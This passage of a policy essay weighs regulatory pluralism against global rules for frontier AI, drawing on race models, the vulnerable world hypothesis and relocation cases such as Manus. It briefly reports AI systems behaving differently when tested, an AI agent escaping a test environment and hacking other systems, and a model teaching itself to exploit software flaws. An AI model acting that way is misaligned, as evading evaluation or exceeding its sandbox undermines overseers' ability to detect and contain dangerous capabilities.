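In this model, a central authority can help if it lets the districts experiment first and then imposes one policy on both. Each district wants its own policy to be chosen, so it has more reason to experiment and to pick something the other could accept. The drawback is that one district may end up with a policy it likes less. According to Stanford GSB (2015), Callander describes the ideal as a "clumsy central government" that can nudge states but can't dictate very much.

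The benefit depends on the central authority waiting for results and choosing a policy based on them. The model also leaves out harm that crosses borders and the possibility that the central authority prefers its own policy regardless of the results. Once every jurisdiction has the same policy, the comparison ends, so if conditions change later, as they did for mortgages, no jurisdiction is still trying the alternative.

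### What differences between AI rules have taught

Several large jurisdictions are already trying different AI rules. The EU has one law for its 27 members that puts stricter duties on riskier uses. China requires companies to register algorithms and oversees AI systems throughout their life cycle, while the United States relies on voluntary guidance and sector-specific laws, as *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) summarises. American states have added their own laws. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California has the most, and state laws include duties to disclose or label AI-generated content.

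China also tests AI rules within its own borders, where local authorities have issued experimental regulations. The national government had not yet adopted them when *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) was published. Callander and Harstad recommend roughly this approach of trying rules locally before imposing them nationally.

American politicians have been considering the reverse order. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast,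 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Whatever the merits of a single national law, overriding the states this early would stop many of the trials before they had produced much evidence.

So far we have learned little from the differences about which rules prevent harm. In 2025 the economist Raghuram Rajan wrote in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* that America regulates too little and too late, and Europe too much and too soon. He pointed out that no European company is among the leaders in generative AI. But American companies were already ahead when the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so the Act cannot have created the gap, though it may help to preserve it.

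Howell (2024) reported in *Competition in AI Regulation* that Meta had decided not to launch its AI assistant in Europe because of data protection law. The example shows that strict rules can have a visible cost, a delayed product, but not whether Europeans were better off without it.

The approaches may also be too different to compare. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites research finding that the European, American and Chinese frameworks follow incompatible logics, rather than applying the same values in different ways. If China reports fewer cases of some harm, the cause could be registration, censorship, different products or underreporting. Enforcement also differs, so similar laws may have different effects. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares policy in eight jurisdictions, but a score for a country's policies can't show what would have happened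 without them.

Smaller differences between similar places may be more informative. American states restrict who may give legal advice, but they differ in how they treat AI systems that give it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that Colorado has a policy of not prosecuting in some cases, and that Utah and Arizona allow supervised trials. If the systems give bad advice, most of the harm will fall on clients in those states, and a legislature can end the trial. This is close to what Brandeis had in mind, although a state would still need to record how clients fared with and without the AI.

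### Two ways a global AI regulator could be wrong

Like a medicines agency, an AI regulator can refuse something safe or approve something dangerous. Suppose a global regulator mistakenly banned AI systems from diagnosing patients without a doctor. People who live far from any doctor would keep dying of treatable diseases. No country would have records showing that AI could have saved them, so the regulator might keep the ban for decades.

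Howell thinks quickly converging on one set of rules for all forms of the new AI would be the worst possible outcome, because nobody yet knows which rules will work. This is a good argument about most uses of AI, but it is weaker against narrow worldwide bans, which leave everything else open to experiment.

Now suppose the regulator approved any model that passed a standard set of tests. Developers would train their models to pass, much as banks bought whichever assets required the least capital. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A gap in the standard tests could then leave the same flaw in every approved model.

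Regulators that use different tests could catch some of each other's mistakes before anyone is harmed. Suppose three regulators each miss a flaw 20% of the time. If their tests share no blind spots, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Requiring all three approvals would also block more safe models. If each regulator wrongly rejects a safe model 10% of the time, the model has a 27% chance of being rejected by at least one. The extra protection exists only if one regulator's refusal also stops the model elsewhere, because otherwise the developer can release it wherever it passed.

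### When everyone is in the same experiment

National regulation could protect American children from thalidomide because the drug harmed only the families who took it. A national ban would not protect a country from a botnet like the one Amodei fears, or from an AI-assisted pandemic, if it began elsewhere. If the cautious countries were right about the danger, they would suffer the same disaster as the permissive one, leaving no unaffected group for comparison and perhaps no survivors. Rajan, who wants America and Europe to keep different rules, concedes that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up.

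Regulators may also misjudge which harms will stay local. In May 2007, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke said he did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages to the rest of the economy, as Romano recounts. Banks and governments survived that mistake and could change the rules afterwards. But copies of a dangerous AI model may keep running on other people's computers after its developer withdraws it.

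Regulators can still learn from near misses. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident did little damage, and other companies could learn from it without repeating it. But a small accident reveals only the dangers that appear at a small scale. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. If the harm stays within one country, some governments can act while others wait, and both can learn from the result. But countries that act early against a catastrophe that would reach everyone remain exposed to whatever the waiting countries allow.

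## Why one permissive jurisdiction can endanger all the others

A careful country's remaining exposure depends on how different countries' efforts combine. Economists usually assume that a shared good is the sum of what everyone contributes, so one shirker makes little difference. Hirshleifer (1983) set out two other rules in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. Families who each maintain a stretch of sea wall around a low island face this rule, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch however high the others build. Under the best-shot rule, everyone gets the largest amount that anyone provides. This rule applies to laboratories looking for a vaccine, because one success is enough.

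The economist Scott Barrett applied these ideas to countries, using smallpox as a leading example of a weakest-link problem. As long as the virus circulated in any country, every other country had to keep guarding against it. The last natural infection did not occur until 1977, in Somalia.

Pluralism combines the two rules. The journalist in the opening case and the company each need only one state to take them in, so her safety depends on the most welcoming state, and everyone else's safety depends on the least careful one. If each of ten states independently has a 20% chance of accepting a given applicant, a dissident has an 89% chance of finding a host, and so does a reckless AI developer.

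Suppose *n* countries host frontier AI, each with a probability *q* of causing a global catastrophe over some period. If their risks are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is (1 − *q*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is 2%, the probability of a catastrophe is 5.9% with three countries and 18% with ten.

Real hosts would differ in risk. If nine have a risk of 0.1% each and the tenth has a risk of 10%, the total is 10.8%. Halving the risk at all nine careful hosts lowers the total only to 10.4%, while halving it at the careless one lowers the total to 5.9%. This is close to Hirshleifer's rule, though not exactly the same, since the careful hosts still add a little risk.

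Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people shirk least under the weakest-link rule, where the lowest contribution determines the outcome for everyone, presumably because nobody else can make up for their shirking. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) found that countries can sustain cooperation without an outside enforcer in a similar case. But its model starts with identical countries, whereas a small host country bears little of the expected harm and so has much less reason to match its neighbours' care.

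### When every host means well

Even without greed, honest disagreement can lead one permissive jurisdiction to endanger the others, as Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, any of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the global temperature drops by almost a degree. When any one actor can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome. Bostrom and his coauthors call this the unilateralist's curse.

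In their model, an action has a true value *V* for the common good, whoever takes it. Each actor sees *V* plus a random error and goes ahead if the result is above zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and *V* is −1, so that the action is harmful, a single actor goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. At least one of four does so about half the time, and at least one of twenty 97% of the time. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. As the group grows, the average estimate tends to get closer to *V*, but the highest estimate, which determines whether anyone goes ahead, tends to rise further above it.

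Actors can reduce the problem by sharing evidence, by holding their own estimates to a higher standard before they act, or by letting a group decide. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and a conference at Asilomar the following year produced guidelines. Obeying national law is not enough when an activity has worldwide effects, because the nation most optimistic about the activity is the most likely to permit it.

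The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If any one actor can block a decision, the outcome depends on whoever is most pessimistic about it, as with a veto in the UN Security Council or a treaty that every signatory must ratify. A world of independent states may therefore allow too many dangerous projects and agree on too few rules against them.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record may not support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his peers with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this concession. But Bostrom and colleagues also argue that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that mavericks once had to overcome a strong bias towards obedience. The record also includes only acts that the world survived. Rabbits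 overran much of Australia's farmland after Thomas Austin imported them in 1859, but that damage was limited to one continent. We can learn little from such cases about actions that could ruin every continent.

Actors may also be less naive than the model assumes. According to *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, actors who learn from one another's behaviour suffer less from the unilateralist's curse. A government that sees nineteen others turn a company away should consider whether they know something it doesn't, but it may be less likely to do so if the company offers a high rent.

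### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers a world where one such mistake, or one crime, could be enough to devastate civilisation. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

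1. If technological development continues, people will at some point be able to devastate civilisation. He means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.
2. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
3. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are at stake.
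4. Motives vary. Many people and states pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.
5. Devastation is therefore extremely likely unless the conditions in premises 2 to 4 change enough.

Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

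| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| 2b | Very many people gain by each doing slight harm | Global warming several times worse than ours |
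| 0 | A hidden danger surprises even well-coordinated users | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Bostrom classifies a race to build superintelligence as type 2a, because the leading developer may have to either launch an unsafe system or give up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. An AI model that let any biology student start a pandemic would be type 1.

Bostrom considers four remedies. The first, stopping all technological development, is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The second, changing people's motives, would do little against type-1 vulnerabilities. He guesses that halving the number of would-be destroyers would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because the other half would remain.

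That leaves preventive policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme version of policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers can intervene at once. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing addresses type 1, while type 2a requires governance strong enough to restrain states. Some dangers require both, because a state may choose not to police its people. If one misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, Bostrom thinks it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack adequate controls. That would include a state whose constitution protects privacy, which might well be the country that shelters the journalist.

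He does not say whether the world should build such a system. He warns that a captured world government could end political progress, and says he has left out most of the arguments against surveillance and global governance.

### Objections to each premise

The first premise looks weaker if defences improve as fast as threats. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that dangerous technologies usually have antidotes, and that faster progress shortens the wait for them. Cheap vaccines and better masks might stop an engineered pandemic even if no one monitored laboratories. If defences against AI worked this well, a permissive jurisdiction would mainly endanger itself.

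A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that inventing a defence isn't the same as deploying it. A defence may have to work everywhere and all the time, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that an unreleased Anthropic model, Claude Mythos, had taught itself to find and exploit software flaws that had gone undetected for nearly two decades. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, but users have to install the repairs, and an attacker can look for those who haven't. Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) adds that markets undersupply safety, much of which is a public good. Defences might keep up, but probably only if someone pays for them and makes sure they reach everyone.

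Few people would dispute the second premise as a description, since even well-run states fail to prevent every murder. The dispute is about how much damage small groups could do. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups were becoming more destructive. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. This is good evidence against a steady trend, but Bostrom fears a sudden jump in destructive power. Experts may not foresee such a jump. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

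Nuclear weapons are also the best evidence against the third premise. By Bostrom's own account, only nine states have them, treaties helped to keep the number low, and nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki. He replies that decades of effort produced only limited disarmament, even though both superpowers accepted that the danger was real. There may also be solutions short of a world government. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* says that two other conditions could keep competition from deciding the future, namely strong coordination among many states and a defensive advantage large enough for each state to ignore its rivals. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes mapping possible technologies in advance to locate the dangerous ones.

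The fourth premise may hold even though very few people both want to destroy civilisation and are competent enough to do it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, and with a sufficiently lethal pathogen, one success would be enough. With AI, a catastrophe may not require malicious people at all, as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident suggests.

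Even if all four premises hold, a world surveillance state could be worse than the danger it is meant to prevent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that states have carried out many of history's deadliest massacres within their own borders, and that a world surveillance state would have to crush dissent to stay in power. Commenters replied that Bostrom analyses such a state more than he recommends it, and that strict controls could be temporary and limited to certain activities.

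How much surveillance is needed to control frontier AI depends on what it takes to build a dangerous system. Universal surveillance makes sense only if anyone could build one at home with ordinary materials. A training run that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips is closer to enriching uranium, so inspectors could watch a few hundred buildings rather than people's homes. That would no longer be enough if the same capability later ran on a laptop.

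### Why careful developers may still race

So far, each host's risk *q* has been fixed, but competition may raise it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1.
2. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds AI first, so safety slows a team down.
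3. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, it causes a disaster.
4. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team. The cut also adds *ε* to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that value exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety.

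With *μ* and enmity (*e*) both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk, but five still have a 60% chance of disaster. So reducing enmity can help as much as reducing the number of teams.

Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

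The model's most surprising result was that disaster becomes more likely when teams learn each other's capabilities. For two teams with maximum enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information can raise or lower the risk, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and harder when they learn that they are close. *Safety Not Guaranteed* similarly finds that a state that is far behind usually holds back from a risky technology unless it catches up. This is somewhat reassuring about small countries, but much less so if one of them rents its data centres to a company at the frontier.

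The teams in the 2013 model also choose their safety level only once, so they can't slow down in response to one another, but in newer models they can. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the risk of disaster grows as AI capability runs further ahead of safety. At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and holding back can be stable outcomes, and higher risk favours holding back. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, each firm would prefer to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms can't observe well whether their rivals have stopped, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to give up.

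These results bear on the July letter from AI company staff, which more than 1,200 people had signed by the time of the Axios report. The signatories said that no company could risk slowing down alone, which Axios called a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company would keep racing even if it knew that all the others had stopped, so only punishment or reward could make it stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, reliable proof that the others had stopped would be enough. Such proof may therefore help to end a race, even though information about who is ahead may make it more dangerous. A single host that refuses inspectors could keep everyone else racing, because they would have no reliable proof that companies there had stopped.

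The danger also depends on whether developers believe the risk is high. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what they would have done if the calculation had left a 1% chance of ignition, and resolving the doubt would have taken ten more years of study. He thinks they might have gone ahead for fear of Hitler. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI.

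### Adding the two dangers together

Adding jurisdictions makes universal tyranny less likely and a catastrophe more likely. Take the earlier figure of *p* = 0.2 for the chance that any one jurisdiction falls under lasting tyranny, and let *q* = 0.02. The combined risk is then roughly *p*^*n* + 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. (Adding the two slightly overstates the risk, because both could happen.)

We now add a floor, meaning a small set of prohibitions that apply everywhere, and assume that it cuts *q* to 0.002. We also assume a 1% chance that someone captures its enforcers, uses their power for other purposes, and rules everyone permanently.

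| Number of jurisdictions | All fall | At least one causes a catastrophe | Sum | Sum with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.0% | 22% | 21% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 18% | 18% | 3.0% |

Without a floor, three jurisdictions are safest, and ten are nearly as dangerous as one. With a floor, the risk is 2% or 3% for any number from three to ten. These inputs are invented, so the results don't establish three as the right number of jurisdictions.

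When hosts' failures are linked, the risk of tyranny rises but the risk of catastrophe falls. If a tenth of the risk of tyranny comes from a common cause, as in the earlier example, the risk without a floor at *n* = 10 rises from 18% to 20%. But if all ten hosts ran the same AI system with the same possible flaw, either all of them would fail or none would, and the chance of catastrophe would be 2% instead of 18%. A race would increase the chance of catastrophe by raising *q* as more hosts joined.

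The sum also gives equal weight to permanent rule and a catastrophe. Someone who thought permanent rule more than about sixteen times as bad as a catastrophe would reject the floor at *n* = 10, because its 1% chance of capture would outweigh the catastrophes it prevented. With equal weights, the floor is worth having unless its chance of capture exceeds about 16% with ten jurisdictions, or about 5% with three.

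The formula also uses *n* for both the number of jurisdictions that can offer refuge and the number that can host frontier AI, but these numbers can differ. If only three of ten jurisdictions could host frontier AI, the combined risk would be 5.9% even without a floor. This is a reason to limit the number of hosts rather than the number of countries.

The floor's benefit also depends on which hosts stay outside it. If one of the ten hosts ignored it and kept its risk at 2%, the total risk would rise from 3% to 4.8%. If developers turned away by the other nine then moved there and raised its risk to 10%, the total would be about 13%.

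## Whether AI development moves to escape regulation

The rise to 13% assumes that developers turned away by careful countries would move to the careless one. AI companies often warn that they might, but there seems to be no documented case of a frontier developer moving its training runs abroad to escape safety rules. This is weaker evidence against relocation than it seems, because most frontier developers work in the United States or China, and the American ones have had few binding safety rules to escape. Companies have moved for other reasons, and those moves give some idea of how easily a developer could move to escape regulation.

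### What can move, and how fast

The parts of an AI company move at very different speeds. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| What moves | Time needed | What holds it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | Weeks or months | Investors, tax, the home state's power over the owners |
| Staff | Months | Visas, families, skilled colleagues nearby |
| Training run, to a rented data centre | Days or weeks | Shortage of free chips |
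| Training run, to a new data centre | A year or more | Power, chips, capital |
| Model weights | Minutes or hours | Security, and the chips needed to run the model |
| Sales | Can't move | Customers |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can send that abroad in about 27 minutes.

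Training is much harder to move. A hundred thousand chips that each draw 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, need 150 megawatts, about as much as 120,000 American homes use. Few places can supply that much power at short notice, and American export controls restrict who may buy the best chips.

A company that changes only its legal seat may keep the same engineers and computers, so the risk changes little. The location of the training run and the weights matters more, because the government there can send in inspectors or cut the power.

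### The arbitrage game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, which goes like this:

1. A state decides whether to regulate. If it doesn't, companies operate freely and its citizens bear any harm.
2. If it does, companies comply or evade. Those that comply adapt their products to the local rules.
3. If some evade, the state can tolerate this, which leaves gaps in its protection. Or it can escalate, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home.
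4. Companies can then give in or leave the market, as Google and Meta did in China rather than follow its censorship laws.

Companies are more likely to comply when evasion would cost them more, or when they fear escalation. Suppose complying costs a company *c*, and moving or restructuring costs *m*. If the company evades, the state escalates with probability *π*, and the company then loses *L*, the value of its business there. The company evades if *m* + *πL* < *c*. If *c* is €100 million, *m* is €40 million and *L* is €2 billion, evasion costs less than complying only if the chance of escalation is below 3%. If the company sells nothing in that state, *L* is close to zero, and evasion costs less even if the state is certain to escalate.

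When several states play at once, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple local regimes | States keep different rules and accept some arbitrage | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the US |
| Harmonisation | States agree on common rules or recognise each other's | Reviews of company mergers |
| Unilateral imposition | Companies follow one large market's rules everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
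| Fragmentation | Companies build separate products or abandon markets | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

Lancieri and his coauthors expect mostly fragmentation, with states insisting on their own rules in areas such as compute and training data but cooperating where the benefits are clear. Their academic paper, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation that may lead states with similar interests to form clubs with common rules.

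The game fits harmful products better than catastrophic risk, because a company that withdraws from a country can still endanger it from abroad.

The permissive host can also be a large country, not just a small one seeking revenue. Lancieri and colleagues suggest that President Trump's order of January 2025, which withdrew several of his predecessor's AI safety measures, may invite companies to move to the United States. Developers already there have no need to move, which is probably the simplest explanation for why developers have not so far relocated to escape safety rules. That explanation would no longer hold if the United States adopted strict rules.

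### Threats to leave

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles down the coast. It warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move, but it names none that have. Most evidence for such moves consists of similar warnings, many from the companies themselves.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects several warnings that AI development will move abroad, many of which concern something other than safety. Anthropic told the US government in 2025 that a shortage of energy might force American developers to relocate overseas. In a consultation about copyright, OpenAI told the British government that investment and talent would go where the rules encouraged AI development. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were considering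 moving their headquarters abroad, and the group pointed to a lack of capital and skilled people.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. The Act passed the following year, and OpenAI still sells in Europe.

A company risks little by making such a threat, and may get a weaker law in return. When companies do act, they seem more likely to withhold a product than to move. Meta withheld its AI assistant in Europe, and Apple, citing legal uncertainty, has delayed or avoided launching some of its latest AI there.

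Abiri's main reply to the warnings is that regulation is less of a burden than companies claim, and that their rivals face it too. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023. Baidu, one of its largest technology companies, had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Abiri also cites the law professor Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weakness in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. If she is right, strict regulation would not be the main reason developers leave Europe, and relaxing it would not be enough to attract many.

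Some of his other evidence is less convincing. Companies that completed tests in a supervised scheme run by Britain's financial regulator later received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But better companies may have been more likely to apply, get in and finish.

Bradford's argument also concerns privacy and competition law, which raise a company's costs but let it keep operating. A ban on a kind of training run could stop a company from building its next model. In the formula above, *c* would then be the value of that model, perhaps many billions, and a company might accept a very expensive move to avoid losing it. So we can learn little from the record of ordinary regulation about how developers would respond to the strictest rules now under discussion.

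### Manus

Manus is the best-documented case of an AI company that did move. Butterfly Effect, a Beijing start-up, launched it in March 2025 as an agent for tasks such as coding and market research. In mid-2025, the company put a holding company in the Cayman Islands and moved its operations to Singapore. It took 40 core engineers and laid off the rest of its 120 employees, according to an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion.

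People have suggested several motives for the move:

- **American investment rules.** The US Treasury was reportedly reviewing a $75 million funding round led by Benchmark, a Californian investor, under rules that restrict investment in Chinese AI.
- **American models.** Manus runs on other companies' models, and Internet Governance Project's *Identity engineering* (2026) reports that it wanted to keep using ones such as Claude.
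- **Chips.** Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, notes that a Singaporean company could more easily get Nvidia's best processors. Manus denied that this was the reason, saying it did not develop large language models and so didn't need them, as Malay Mail (2025) reported.
- **Chinese rules.** The move allowed Manus to get around limits on transferring intellectual property and capital out of China, according to Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*.

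None of these is a safety rule. The closest is in KrASIA's *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?*, which cites reports that the company mainly wanted to reduce its exposure to tightening Chinese regulation and geopolitical risk. The regulation might include rules on AI content or security, but the description is too vague to tell.

The Chinese government didn't accept that Manus had left. An analysis by RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, explains that a relocated company's value may still depend on talent, research, data and know-how from China, and that Beijing therefore saw the sale as a national security matter. In March 2026, officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that their former staff kept working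 at Meta's Singapore office. On 27 April, China's main economic planning agency ordered the parties to undo the sale.

It was unclear at first how they could do so, since the staff had joined Meta and investors had already received their money. But in August, Manus announced that it was separating from Meta and would delete some user data from after the deal, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reported that Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders back in charge, after Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back for $2 billion. Singapore said only that the affair had broken no local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns. By October, Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) described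 the attempt to expand beyond China as a failure.

Manus should have been unusually easy to move, because it needed neither a large data centre nor its own model. Yet China reversed the sale within a year of the move, partly because the founders came back when officials called them. A founder who stayed in Singapore, or who had no family or property in China, would have been harder to pressure. Gordon expects that Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the start.

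For the journalist in the opening case, the method matters as much as the result. Beijing stopped two people from leaving the country to get a company back.

### Data centres abroad

Manus moved its headquarters and some of its staff, and large amounts of computing have also moved across borders. According to DIGITIMES, the data centre company DayOne doubled its financing in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, to 30 billion ringgit in October 2026, as the capacity it bills for passed one gigawatt. One gigawatt would power more than six of the hundred-thousand-chip clusters described above.

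Regulation helped send data centres to Johor. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 because of their power and land use, and resumed only in 2022, under tight conditions. Developers built in Johor instead, where power and land were cheaper and customers in Singapore were close by. So companies do build elsewhere when a rule stops them from building at home and there is a good site nearby. But Singapore's rule was about power and land use, and the developers weren't trying to avoid AI safety inspections.

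In the Gulf, the attractions are cheap energy, state capital and governments that can approve large projects quickly. In May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, and OpenAI soon joined its first phase. The American government was a partner and controlled the supply of chips, so the project hardly escaped American authority. But the buildings and power supply are in Abu Dhabi, so if the two governments later disagreed about a training run there, American officials could refuse to supply more chips but could not enter the site and turn off the ones already installed.

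Chinese developers use computing abroad mainly because American export controls keep the best chips out of China. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of data on hard drives in their suitcases, to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. This is regulatory arbitrage, and it shows that a developer can move a training run without moving the company, as long as someone will rent it the chips.

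The rule these developers avoided came from a foreign government and was meant to slow China down, so this case is weak evidence about whether they would also flee a Chinese safety rule. Their method would work just as well for escaping a safety rule, though, unless the host country or the chip supplier stopped them. The new American controls of November 2026 on rented compute are meant to stop Chinese customers from using this method.

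### Access to the European market

A state can also regulate developers based elsewhere if they want to sell there. The EU AI Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world that places an AI system or model on the European market. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) explains that the Act can also apply when people in the EU use the output of a system that runs elsewhere. Foreign providers may have to appoint a representative in the EU. A developer that moved from California to Dubai would therefore have the same duties under the Act as before.

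Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their providers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €30 billion in sales, the maximum would be €900 million. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs up to €400,000 for some systems, so a frontier developer would have little reason to leave the European market to avoid that cost.

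The Commission may soon test these powers on two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that such testing is research, which the Act exempts.

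The research exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues list it among the openings for what they call "avoision", meaning conduct that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They compare it to the research exemption in international whaling rules, under which Japan killed about 330 whales a year.

A company could train a model outside Europe and use it only internally, for example to design the next model. If it sells nothing in the EU and no one there uses the output, the Commission has no sale to ban, even on a generous reading of its powers. The company in the opening case could do this, and a training run in which an AI designs its own successor may be most dangerous before there is any product. If the company sells other models in Europe, the Commission has some practical leverage over it, but a developer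 with patient investors could do without European customers for years.

The other gap is open release, because once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy and run it without buying anything. The Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but not from those it places on the most capable models. The Commission could fine a developer that does business in Europe, but people would still have their copies. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and other developers soon built a family of models on them.

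### China's limits on departure

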